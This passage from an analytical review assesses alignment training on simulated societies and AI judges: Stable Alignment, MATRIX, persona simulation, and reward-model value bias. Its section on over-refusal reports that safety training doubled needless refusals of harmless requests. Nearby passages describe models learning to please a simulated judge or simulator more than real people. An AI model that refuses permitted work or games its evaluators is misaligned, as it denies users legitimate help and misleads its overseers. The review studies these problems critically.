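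| Model | Ordinary questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before alignment training | 5.49 | 2.52 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the best answers | 6.31 | 3.49 |
| Reward model and reinforcement learning | 5.69 | 5.22 |
| DPO | 6.54 | 5.83 |
| RRHF, which learns from rankings | 6.40 | 6.24 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation and self-critic | 6.56 | 6.59 |
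| Stable Alignment, all three stages | 7.35 | 8.23 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 |

Even the reward model was trained on simulated ratings, so the table compares ways of using the same data. Stable Alignment's lead over DPO is therefore not evidence that SANDBOX produces better data than human raters do.

The lead also has little to do with the contrastive loss. On ordinary questions, Stable Alignment scored slightly below DPO with imitation examples alone and level with it once self-critic examples were added. Realignment then added 0.79 points, almost all of the final 0.81-point lead. On adversarial questions, realignment added 1.64 points, about two thirds of the lead.

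Realignment examples put a bad answer in the prompt, and so does the adversarial test. The model was therefore trained on the kind of attack used to test it, and it might do worse against other kinds. If the DPO data contained only answers to plain questions, part of DPO's deficit comes from the format of that data, and a developer could add prompts containing bad answers to DPO training. But the match in format can't be the whole explanation, because realignment also helped with ordinary questions.

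Stable Alignment beat RRHF by only 2 to 6 percentage points on three multiple-choice tests of moral judgment, whose topics the simulation did not cover. It scored 53% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while RRHF scored 38% and DPO scored 36%.

Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare answers side by side. The judges rated Stable Alignment at least as good as ChatGPT in 66% of comparisons on ordinary questions and 69% on adversarial ones. In a separate study, 206 people in the United States rated answers on a seven-point scale. Stable Alignment scored 5.52 for harmlessness, close to ChatGPT's 5.69 and well above the 4.25 for supervised fine-tuning. Raters also found it more engaging than ChatGPT (4.68 against 4.15), which makes sense because the agents in SANDBOX had rated answers for engagement.

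### What does the society add?

The method may not need a hundred agents. Liu and colleagues repeated the training with data from a simulation with only one agent, which had no neighbours to comment on its drafts. The last column of the table gives the share of the full improvement achieved with this agent's data.

| Starting model | Test | Before | One agent | Society | One agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
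| LLaMA-1 with Alpaca | Human rating | 5.49 | 7.22 | 7.35 | 93% |
| | Toxicity | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 29% |
| LLaMA-2 with Alpaca | Human rating | 5.73 | 7.26 | 7.42 | 91% |
| | Toxicity | 10.9 | 12.2 | 14.2 | 39% |

The society added very little according to the human ratings. Its 0.13-point advantage with LLaMA-1 could easily be noise. The standard error of such a difference is about 0.15 if the spreads printed beside the scores are standard deviations across the 200 questions.

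The toxicity test gives the model openings that often lead to offensive text. The society seems to account for most of the change on this test, which would be the paper's best evidence that interaction helps, but it is unclear what the scores mean. The paper marks higher scores as better, names the scorer as "PerplexityAPI", and says that it follows the procedure in Meta's original LLaMA paper. That procedure used Perspective, a Google tool that gives more toxic text higher scores. If these are Perspective scores, the society's data made the model more toxic, and to a greater degree than data from a single agent did.

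The comparison may also change more than the number of agents. The full dataset comes from three societies that ran on three OpenAI models, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which model played the single agent or whether it produced as many examples. Fewer or less varied examples could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the single agent's inability to improve during the simulation.

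They also compared their interaction data with data from agents that had no memory, a setting they call vanilla distillation. The model trained on the interaction data learned faster and reached a higher final score, but the scores came from a reward model, not human raters.

### How much of the gain is distillation?

If one agent's data produces more than 90% of the improvement in human ratings, the improvement most likely comes from that agent's own ability. A 7-billion-parameter model learned from OpenAI models many times its size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results resemble those of earlier research, in which small models that imitated large ones became safer without matching them in knowledge or reasoning.

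Stable Alignment also brought other starting models to similar scores. Before any alignment training, LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2 and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 scored between 4.34 and 7.33 on the ordinary questions. After Stable Alignment, all four scored between 7.30 and 7.55, just below ChatGPT's 7.72. The larger PaLM 2 gained only 0.22 points. This convergence fits the explanation that the models learn from the same teachers, although the scores might also bunch together because human raters seldom give much higher ones.

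Adding the self-critic examples raised the TruthfulQA score from 40% to 47%, and realignment raised it to 53%. Neighbours' reactions seem an unlikely source of facts about common misconceptions unless those facts are already in the models that play the neighbours.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), a more general study of preference data, found that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred answers and much less on that of the rejected ones. This also suggests that it matters who writes the good answers. But in SANDBOX, supervised fine-tuning on the best answers produced only 44% of Stable Alignment's improvement on ordinary questions and 17% on adversarial ones. The remainder came from examples that also included bad answers, ratings and criticism. OpenAI's models produced these too, so the remainder may still be distillation, but of those models' judgment rather than their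 style.

The agents did not have to include the best models available, such as GPT-4. When Liu and colleagues used only agents without reward-model training, such as text-davinci-002, the trained model scored 7.31 on ordinary questions and 8.22 on adversarial ones, almost the same as with all three societies. But text-davinci-002 was still 25 times the size of the model being trained, and the observers' ratings presumably still came from gpt-3.5-turbo.

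A cleaner test would run the simulated society on the model to be trained. Pang and colleagues did something close to this when they rebuilt Stable Alignment to compare it with MATRIX. They ran all 100 agents on their own base model.

### MATRIX without a stronger teacher

Pang and colleagues started from Wizard-Vicuna, an open model without safety training, and tested the 30-billion-parameter version on 100 questions from each of four datasets. GPT-4 compared two answers to each question in both orders and chose the better one or declared a tie. The table shows the win and loss percentages for the model trained on MATRIX data.

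| Opponent | Anthropic's dataset | PKU-SafeRLHF | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 84–6 | 80–11 | 84–2 | 82–9 |
| Revision under written principles | 89–5 | 81–11 | 76–6 | 90–6 |
| AI preferences under principles | 84–10 | 80–15 | 71–10 | 72–10 |
| Rebuilt Stable Alignment | 80–4 | 80–7 | 78–13 | 73–13 |
| RLCD | 66–21 | 62–18 | 44–41 | 50–33 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65–26 | 64–30 | 74–21 | 58–33 |

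The comparison with revision under written principles comes closest to isolating the effect of the simulated scene, because the two methods otherwise work in much the same way. MATRIX won easily, but by about the same margin as it beat the untrained base model, so revision under principles seems to have produced almost no improvement here. Bai and colleagues had obtained clear improvements with that approach, which suggests that Pang and colleagues' version of it was a weak baseline.

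The rebuilt Stable Alignment did no better. This result is relevant to distillation because the base model played every agent, and it apparently learned very little from peer ratings. But the original training code was unavailable, so Pang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning on the highest-rated answers. Their version therefore lacked both the stronger teachers and the realignment examples, and either omission could explain the poor result. The result is also not evidence that MATRIX beats the published method.

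RLCD was the strongest method compared with MATRIX apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo on AdvBench and HarmfulQA. In RLCD, a model answers each question twice, once with a prompt that encourages harmlessness and once with one that encourages harm, and training favours the first answer, with no scene or judge. MATRIX led RLCD by 44% to 41% on AdvBench, which is effectively a tie, because with 100 questions the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. Its lead on HarmfulQA was just under two standard errors. With 13-billion-parameter models, MATRIX won more clearly, by 61% to 25% on AdvBench and 51% to 17% on HarmfulQA. A simulated scene thus appears to improve on contrasting prompts, but not reliably, and by much less than it improves on the other methods.

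GPT-4 was told to consider helpfulness, depth, creativity and detail as well as harmlessness, which favours the longer answers that MATRIX trains models to give. When GPT-4 judged only harmlessness on Anthropic's dataset, MATRIX's wins against RLCD fell from 66% to 46%, its losses fell from 21% to 16%, and ties rose from 13% to 38%. MATRIX still won about three quarters of the comparisons that weren't ties. But in many cases, GPT-4 had evidently preferred MATRIX's answer for some reason other than safety.

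Training on MATRIX data left the model's score unchanged at 6.99 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. Training on AI preferences guided by written principles lowered it to 6.60. On a test of social bias, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the unstereotyped answer more often after training on MATRIX data, with accuracy rising from 42% to 46% for gender, 34% to 48% for age and 44% to 50% for race.

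### More characters and better simulators

Pang and colleagues found that the share of harmless answers rose with the number of characters in the scene, and rose further when they interacted more. They attribute this to the wider range of viewpoints. But a bigger scene also involves more text to read and more computation, either of which might help even without any social content.

Two of their comparisons partly test whether extra computation explains the improvement. In one, three copies of the model debated the answer for three rounds. In the other, the model wrote 16 answers and a reward model picked the best. MATRIX, used here to simulate a scene before each answer, beat the debate in 71% to 88% of cases and the best of 16 answers in 75% to 84%, so extra computation alone is not enough to match it. Pang and colleagues did not try the more direct test of replacing the scene with an equally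 long list of possible consequences that has no characters.

The model that runs the simulation matters more than the one that writes the first draft. When a 7-billion-parameter model did both jobs, the answers beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo 41% of the time. Replacing only the simulator with a 30-billion-parameter model raised this to 61%, and replacing the drafter too raised it only to 66%. Good simulation evidently takes a capable model, but developers who use a larger model to help a smaller one can no longer claim that the method works without distillation.

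### The human ratings against GPT-4

The best-known claim about MATRIX is that people preferred a 13-billion-parameter model trained with it to GPT-4. Thirty-five volunteers each compared answers to 25 questions, giving 875 ratings. They gave another 875 for the 30-billion-parameter version, which they also preferred to GPT-4 overall.

All the questions came from a pool of 100 harmful requests. Pang and colleagues conclude that their model is better aligned with human values than GPT-4, but this test mostly compares styles of refusal. People may well prefer the MATRIX model's explanations to a one-sentence refusal from GPT-4. The ratings don't cover requests that a model should fulfil, and because they come from 35 people and 100 questions, they are weaker evidence than 875 independent judgments would be.

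### Simulated data against human data

To find out whether simulated feedback can replace human feedback, researchers would have to train the same model with the same algorithm on equal amounts of each, preferably about the same questions and answers. The closest experiment seems to be one by Tang and colleagues, who used their 1,000-agent simulator to produce safety data. They compared it with three datasets that contain human judgments: Anthropic's, BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, and the simulated data gave the best results.

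This is encouraging, but the datasets differ in much more than who judged the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers in the simulated set, while older models wrote those in the human-rated sets. The starting model had already been trained on other data from the same simulator. One measure used keywords to count how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused, so a model could pass by refusing everything.

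Tang and colleagues also compared simulated requests with the same amount of data from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Across six tests of knowledge, following instructions, mathematics and programming, Llama-3-8B averaged 32.3 after training on the simulated requests and 27.2 after training on WildChat. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.4 and 44.8, respectively. So simulation can produce more useful training requests than a sample of real ones, at least for these tests. The comparison doesn't show that simulation also produces better judgments of what people want.

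Preference training with DPO on the simulated data raised a model's Arena-Hard score from 14.7% to 22.7%. Starting from the same model, DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of answers rated by GPT-4, resulted in a score of 14.0%. AI produced both sets of preferences, so this comparison didn't involve human judgment either.

Human labels are also an imperfect measure. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used an independent reward model to check several preference datasets. In a notable number of pairs, the model scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. This happened with both GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback and the averaged human ratings in HelpSteer. The reward model may be wrong in these cases, but a single round of labels from GPT-4 or human raters is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

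### What does it cost?

Simulated scenes save the cost of human labels, but so does a single AI judge. Large models now agree closely with human judgments, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple setup with such a judge. The model in training wrote four answers to each request, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, scored them for either helpfulness or safety, with a different prompt for each. The developers then ran DPO on pairs of answers with a large gap in score. This kind of preference training involves no characters, discussion or revision.

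A MATRIX scene takes much longer to generate, at 342 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model. Scenes for 6,000 harmful questions would take about 570 hours if run one after another. Training with Stable Alignment took about ten hours on eight A100 processors, and its simulation also required running OpenAI models. Liu and colleagues call their method more scalable than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but DPO doesn't need a reward model either. Tang and colleagues list the resources needed to run the agents as a limitation of their simulator.

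The extra computation would be worthwhile if simulated scenes produced clearly better data than a single judge given the same amount of computation. None of these experiments makes that comparison.

### Do the models refuse too much?

A model that is reluctant to answer anything that sounds dangerous can look very safe in tests made up of harmful questions. The main tests used for Stable Alignment and MATRIX don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest training on longer dialogues, so that a model can find out what a user intends before refusing.

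In principle, thinking about consequences should help a model recognize that a request to kill a Python process is harmless, despite the alarming word. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, tested this idea without simulated characters. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 4,000 answers written by larger models. One version of the data contained only answers, another added reasoning about safety, and a third added reasoning about consequences. Their test includes harmful requests in innocent language and harmless requests in alarming language. XSTest, an older test, also includes harmless requests with alarming words.

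| Model | Training data | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 60.6% | 26.0% | 65.6% |
| | Answers only | 14.8% | 68.8% | 68.7% |
| | Safety reasoning | 19.5% | 55.0% | 68.4% |
| | Consequence reasoning | 16.7% | 53.2% | 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.1% | 17.3% | 70.7% |
| | Answers only | 8.7% | 74.2% | 41.9% |
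| | Safety reasoning | 24.6% | 52.9% | 62.4% |
| | Consequence reasoning | 20.0% | 51.3% | 67.9% |

All three kinds of training made the models much safer, but they also at least doubled needless refusals on Wu and colleagues' own test. Reasoning about consequences increased them least, though its advantage over reasoning about safety was less than two percentage points. That difference may be due to the teacher, since a much larger model wrote the reasoning about consequences. The paper's claim that this training reduces needless refusals holds only for Qwen on XSTest when the trained models are compared with the original ones.

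MATRIX, with its notes only about harm, may well have the same problem. WaltzRL reduced needless refusals, but its reward explicitly counted against them.

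## Do simulated judges only repeat the base model's values?

In MATRIX, one model writes an answer, role-plays the people the answer would affect and criticises the result. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace those of human raters. In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) asks why a model would give a harmful answer if it could identify the harm, and how its judgment could help if it couldn't.

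### The information argument

The sceptical argument relies on the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describe. For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the photograph.

Write $V$ for what people value, $M$ for the models that play the agents and judges, $P$ for their prompts, $Q$ for the pool of questions and $D$ for the resulting training data. Every draft, reaction and rating is a product of $M$, $P$, $Q$ and random numbers that have nothing to do with $V$. It follows that

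$$I(V; D) \le I(V; M, P, Q)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. Adding agents or lengthening their discussions changes $D$ but leaves the right-hand side as it was. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point about ordinary preference training. Turning human preferences into a reward model can only lose information, and having the model write new answers creates none.

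The right-hand side can still be large, because $M$ has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and $P$ contains whatever standard the researchers wrote into the rating prompt. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a model that applies a principle to an answer supplies evidence from its pretraining data about what the principle's words mean and how people apply them. A developer who reads the results and rewrites the prompts also adds information.

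The argument affects the two main methods differently. In MATRIX, $M$ is the model being trained, so apart from the prompts and questions, the data contains no information about human values that the model lacked. In Stable Alignment, $M$ consists of OpenAI's models, so even if the judges only repeat those models' values, LLaMA can learn things it lacked, including indirect information about the preferences of OpenAI's human raters.

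### Knowing and doing

The inequality limits what the data can reveal, not how much training can change behaviour. To resolve the puzzle, Young proposes that a model's internal representations contain more about human values than its ordinary answers show. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with right and wrong, but a question about harm draws directly on the model's representations of values.

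Young expresses this in a simple model. Each answer has a representation $h$, a list of numbers inside the network, and its true safety is $h \cdot v^*$ plus noise. The model tends to write answers that score highly on $h \cdot w$, but when it judges answers under a set of principles, it uses $h \cdot v_c$. Training on those judgments with DPO changes the direction that guides its writing from $w$ to

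$$w + \lambda v_c$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the penalty for leaving the starting model is weaker.

In Young's two-dimensional example, safety is the direction $(1, 0)$. The model writes along $(0.1, 0.995)$, which is almost unrelated to safety, but judges along $(0.95, 0.31)$. Adding the judging direction with $\lambda = 1$ gives a new writing direction of $(1.05, 1.305)$. After this is rescaled to length one, its safety component is 0.63, up from 0.1, even though nothing from outside the model was added.

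If the principles instead bring out the direction $(-0.8, 0.6)$, the same calculation gives a safety component of −0.40 after training, and the model is worse than before. Young warns that principles that don't look malicious, such as asking for "authenticity" or for answers that aren't preachy, might be enough to cause this. The engagement rating in SANDBOX, which discourages stock refusals, carries some of this risk.

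Young also derives a limit on how much principles can help. If $\rho$ is the correlation between true safety and what the representations capture of it, then even with the best principles, the model falls short of what perfect knowledge of safety would achieve by at least $(1-\rho)\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$, where $\sigma_S$ is the standard deviation of safety across answers. With $\rho = 0.8$, the shortfall is at least 0.11 standard deviations, however many scenes the model simulates. The example works so well because Young assumes that the judging direction is close to true safety, and only experiments can establish whether it is.

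Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, provide some evidence for it. They had four models with no training after pretraining label thousands of moral claims, such as that it is polite to quit a job without notice, as true or false. An algorithm that used no human labels searched for the set of labels in which the model could best predict each label from the others and no two contradicted each other.

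On a sample of 2,024 everyday judgments from the Norm Bank collection, these labels agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time for every model. When asked directly, the smallest Llama model had done barely better than guessing. For three of the four models, training on their own labels worked slightly better than training on human labels. The gains were uneven. On another test, the small Llama model improved from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality but only from 52% to 60% on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

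These results show that pretrained models contain a good deal of conventional morality that they don't use when asked directly. The pretraining data may also have included parts of these public datasets. Crowdworkers are a particular group of people, so agreement with them can't show that models also contain the values of groups who write less online.

A model can also fail to recognize the better answer. *RLCD* (2023), which introduced the contrasting-prompts method, found that a preference model trained on AI feedback agreed with people about harmlessness less often than chance. Training on such feedback still reduced harmful answers when a 30-billion-parameter model supplied it, but hardly seemed to help when a 7-billion-parameter model did.

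A more general objection to the sceptical argument is that the inequality ignores limits on computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at board games by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules determine the best moves in principle, but no real learner could find them just by reading the rules. Simulation might likewise help a model work out what its values imply for a particular message to a flatmate. But the rules of chess also determine who has won, and a simulated scene has no equivalent way to determine whether the flatmate is right to feel humiliated, so the extra computation can make the model's values easier to apply without making them more accurate.

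### What the developers say

Young's answer closely matches the view of Pang and colleagues that MATRIX activates knowledge of social norms already in the model. They describe this knowledge as "fragmented and underutilized" after pretraining. The improvement they found without a stronger teacher fits this explanation, but it doesn't establish that the characters caused the improvement. The prompts also include direct questions about potential harm, and those alone might activate the same knowledge.

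Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim for Stable Alignment, that having agents discuss controversial questions encourages "the emergence of social norms." But the content of a norm that emerges from discussion should depend on the discussion, and in SANDBOX the rating prompt fixed most of that content beforehand. A society's results also depended on its underlying model. Larger models generally reached higher combined ratings for alignment and engagement, and models that had already been through alignment training needed fewer interactions to reach them.

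Liu and colleagues' caveats fit the sceptical view better. They concede that their agents may mostly reflect mainstream judgments, and they note that SANDBOX treats norms as static and that its values may be out of date. They suggest giving the agents access to search engines, which would bring in information from outside the model.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to testing whether discussion produces new opinions. The researchers gave six language models the personas of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in groups of six for three rounds. With the model they studied most closely, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, 35% to 50% of agents changed sides, and the transcripts read like real exchanges of reasons. The researchers then repeated the debates but let each agent see only its own earlier remarks.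 In five of the six models, the groups ended up with nearly the same opinions, on average, as in the original debates.

The starting mix of opinions also made little difference. On six of seven questions, groups finished close together whether they began entirely on one side, entirely on the other or evenly split, as expected if the conclusion comes from the underlying model. Other participants had some influence, mainly on the one question on which the personas initially disagreed.

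Jang and colleagues also compared the agents with a citizens' panel that South Korea assembled in 2017 to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after a three-day session. The researchers built agents from the records of 498 survey respondents. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89% depending on the model, but after the debates the majority was against resuming with all six models. Replacing the plant's name with a fictional one hardly changed how closely the agents matched the panel.

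Choosing a policy is different from revising advice after criticism, and SANDBOX instructs agents to use their neighbours' comments. Still, apparent consensus among agents is weak evidence that they worked anything out together.

### Love and freedom

If a judge's values come from its base model, judges built on different base models should have different values. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* on ten leading open reward models, some built from Meta's Llama language models and others from Google's Gemma.

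The researchers used 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. They had each reward model score every word or part of a word in its vocabulary as a possible answer, so the results don't depend on which answers a model happens to write. They then looked up the scores of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", relate to achieving one's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", relate to forming and keeping relationships.

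Llama-based models ranked agency words, such as "freedom" and "opportunity", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Among their ten highest-scoring answers, Gemma-based models had an average of five communion words and no agency words. Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

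The models also differed on a second word list, based on five moral concerns. When asked about good things, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When the question was about bad things, only the difference for care clearly reversed.

Christian and colleagues traced the split between agency and communion back to the language models. It was already present in the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B gave to such words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions. They also used the idea behind DPO, that the difference between two models implies a reward, to ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. To keep words that neither model would ever say from dominating the result, they weighted each difference by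 how likely the word is:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. If Gemma answered "love" 40% of the time and Llama 10%, the score would be 0.25 × log 0.25, or about −0.35. In the actual comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score of more than 85,000 entries, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally widened as the models got larger.

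Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from the small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preferences and settings for both. When they trained on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, but it then stopped narrowing and never closed.

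The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, while the choice of dataset made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely offset the starting model's influence, but this was not always enough. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and 100,000 pairs did not close their gap with the other two. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that team's method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to generate text.

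The controlled runs are strong evidence that training on human preferences doesn't fully overwrite a judge's starting values. They cover one-word answers and reward models with two or three billion parameters, but the same split appears in existing reward models with up to 27 billion.

Christian and colleagues studied trained reward models, whereas the judges in SANDBOX and MATRIX are prompted language models, so the finding may not carry over. A prompted judge might inherit more of the base model's values, because it gets no further training on human preferences for the task, or less, because a detailed rating prompt can specify what to value. A leaning towards freedom or love should matter little when the draft explains how to rob a cash register. It is more likely to matter in the washing-up quarrel, where one judge might reward a message that defends the user's right to a clean kitchen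 and another a message that protects the friendship. All three of Liu and colleagues' societies ran on OpenAI models, so their results can't show whether another model family would have taught different values.

### Can a mixed panel solve the problem?

Developers could combine judges from several companies so that their particular leanings partly cancel out. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate to each other, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

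$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent judges. The measured correlation was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. At that correlation, even a hundred would be worth only about 2.5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Neither figure comes from ratings of social conduct, and values could be more or less correlated than errors about sentences. But the hundred agents in a SANDBOX society all run on one model, so their errors are probably more correlated than those of models from different companies. A panel of models from several families would reduce biases specific to Llama or Gemma, but not the mistakes that all the families share.

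### Do personas add real diversity?

Another way to vary the judges is to describe a different person in each prompt, which does change what models write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a classifier predicted which of 43 personas had produced a text drawn from 145,090 posts and comments by simulated users. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance.

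Recognisable personas can still have the wrong opinions. Before running their debates, Jang and colleagues compared 640 Korean personas with two national surveys. The table shows some of the results for GPT-6-sol as the researchers gave it more information about the person. The first three rows give the share that chose the first of two policies.

| | No persona | "Korean citizen" | Age, sex, education, region | Full life story | Real survey |
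|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 1% | 19% | 89% | 97% | 70% |
| Renewables over recycling technology | 100% | 100% | 76% | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Average gap from survey, eight questions (points) | 41 | 39 | 30 | 31 | |

Demographic details brought the answers about ten points closer to the survey. The life stories did not bring them any closer on average, but they changed individual answers a lot, in one case from well above the real figure to well below it.

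The personas also got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one demographic group supporting a policy more than another, the personas showed the same direction in 49 and the opposite direction in 51. On the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people matched in the same way, so simulating ten night-shift workers might add little to simulating one.

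Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated people on their full sets of answers instead of one question at a time. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 survey questions as a point and measured how far real respondents were from the nearest simulated one. They divided this by the distance between real respondents, so a score of 1 means the simulated people match real ones as closely as another real sample would. On the World Values Survey, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. Picking each answer independently at random, in proportion to how often real people gave it, scored better, at 1.16, even though the people it produces have no consistent outlook.

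That random method has the advantage of using the real answers, which the models did not have. Some larger models, and some that reasoned for longer, came close to it or did better. But no model in any setting matched a statistical method that also accounted for which answers tend to go together.

Preference training may be part of the cause. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side by default. With further training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed it. Training them to identify the answers restored much of the ability. Commercial models learn from a wider mixture of objectives, so the effect on them may be smaller. But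 the finding also qualifies Young's reply, because training can weaken a model's ability to recognise a value as well as its tendency to act on it.

Personas can be useful, but *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) concludes that they need sufficient evidence of how real people behave and a good match with the population in question. Under the information argument, that evidence adds something about $V$ that a demographic label doesn't. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) found that labels can also do harm by shifting errors from one group to another, even when overall accuracy looks stable.

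### Judges and their own answers

A judge may also favour answers because they resemble what it would have written. This could happen in MATRIX and SANDBOX, where a draft's critics run on the same model as its writer.

Simple measurements exaggerate this self-preference. A stronger model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of the effect on questions with verifiable answers. Judges showed less unjustified self-preference when they reasoned at length before the verdict. Judges may also pick their own wrong answers by chance when a question is hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributed an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty, and half of the reported results lost statistical significance after correcting for it.

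*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own outputs over other models' outputs even when both were equally predictable to the judge. The self-preference ratio was 1.48 on a programming test but only 1.03 on a health test, where 1 would mean no bias. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges also overrate less accurate models, especially those from the same company or family as the judge, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake.

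Ratings of social conduct can't be checked against an answer key. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a measure that doesn't need one. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges rank a revised message third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the difference is 2. Researchers could apply this measure to simulated scenes. Some of the outside judges should be people, because outside models may miss the same problems as the model being checked.

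### The experiment that would decide it

The best test would have different base models and real people judge the same scenes. Jang and colleagues came closest, but they compared policy opinions instead of ratings of an assistant's answers, and they didn't train a model on the results.

Researchers could start with 300 drafts like the message about the washing-up, written by people to rule out self-preference. Judges based on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other families would rate each draft three times with the same prompt, once on its own, once after reading a simulated scene of its effects, and once after reading an equally long list of consequences without any characters. The list would separate the effect of the scene from that of extra text. People would rate the same drafts under the same conditions, and some should be in the characters' position, such as flatmates who work nights. Twenty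 people per draft in each condition would mean 18,000 ratings, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons that Christian and colleagues needed to reduce the gap between two models. The researchers would then train copies of one small model on each set of ratings and ask new people to judge the results.

If Llama and Gemma judges disagree in the same direction as their one-word answers, and the scenes don't change this, the judges are mostly repeating their base models' values. If the scenes bring every model family's ratings closer to the people's ratings, and the lists do so less, simulated interaction is bringing out knowledge that the models otherwise don't use. If the scenes bring the families closer to one another but no closer to the people, the agreement would come from an assumption that the models share.

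## Does what a model learns from simulated people carry over to real ones?

A judge with sound values helps little if the simulated people don't behave like real ones. SOTOPIA-π showed that a model can learn to get better ratings from a judge than from people. A model can also learn to handle simulated partners better than it handles real people, because simulated users are usually more polite, forthcoming and predictable.

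### Overfitting to one simulated person

A language model simulating a person tends to keep giving the most typical reaction, which researchers call mode collapse. A model trained against that simulator with reinforcement learning then learns whatever works best for that reaction, even if it works badly for others. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem simulator collapse.

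A simple version of the argument divides people by how they react. Let $p_k$ be the share of real people who react in way $k$, and $q_k$ the share of simulated people who do. If a strategy succeeds with probability $R_k$ against reaction $k$, then success in simulation exceeds success with real people by

$$\sum_k (q_k - p_k)\,R_k$$

Training can therefore raise the model's score by favouring strategies that succeed because of reactions the simulator produces too often. Suppose 95% of simulated flatmates, but only 40% of real ones, forgive anyone who apologises. The table compares two ways to open a conversation about the washing-up, with invented success rates.

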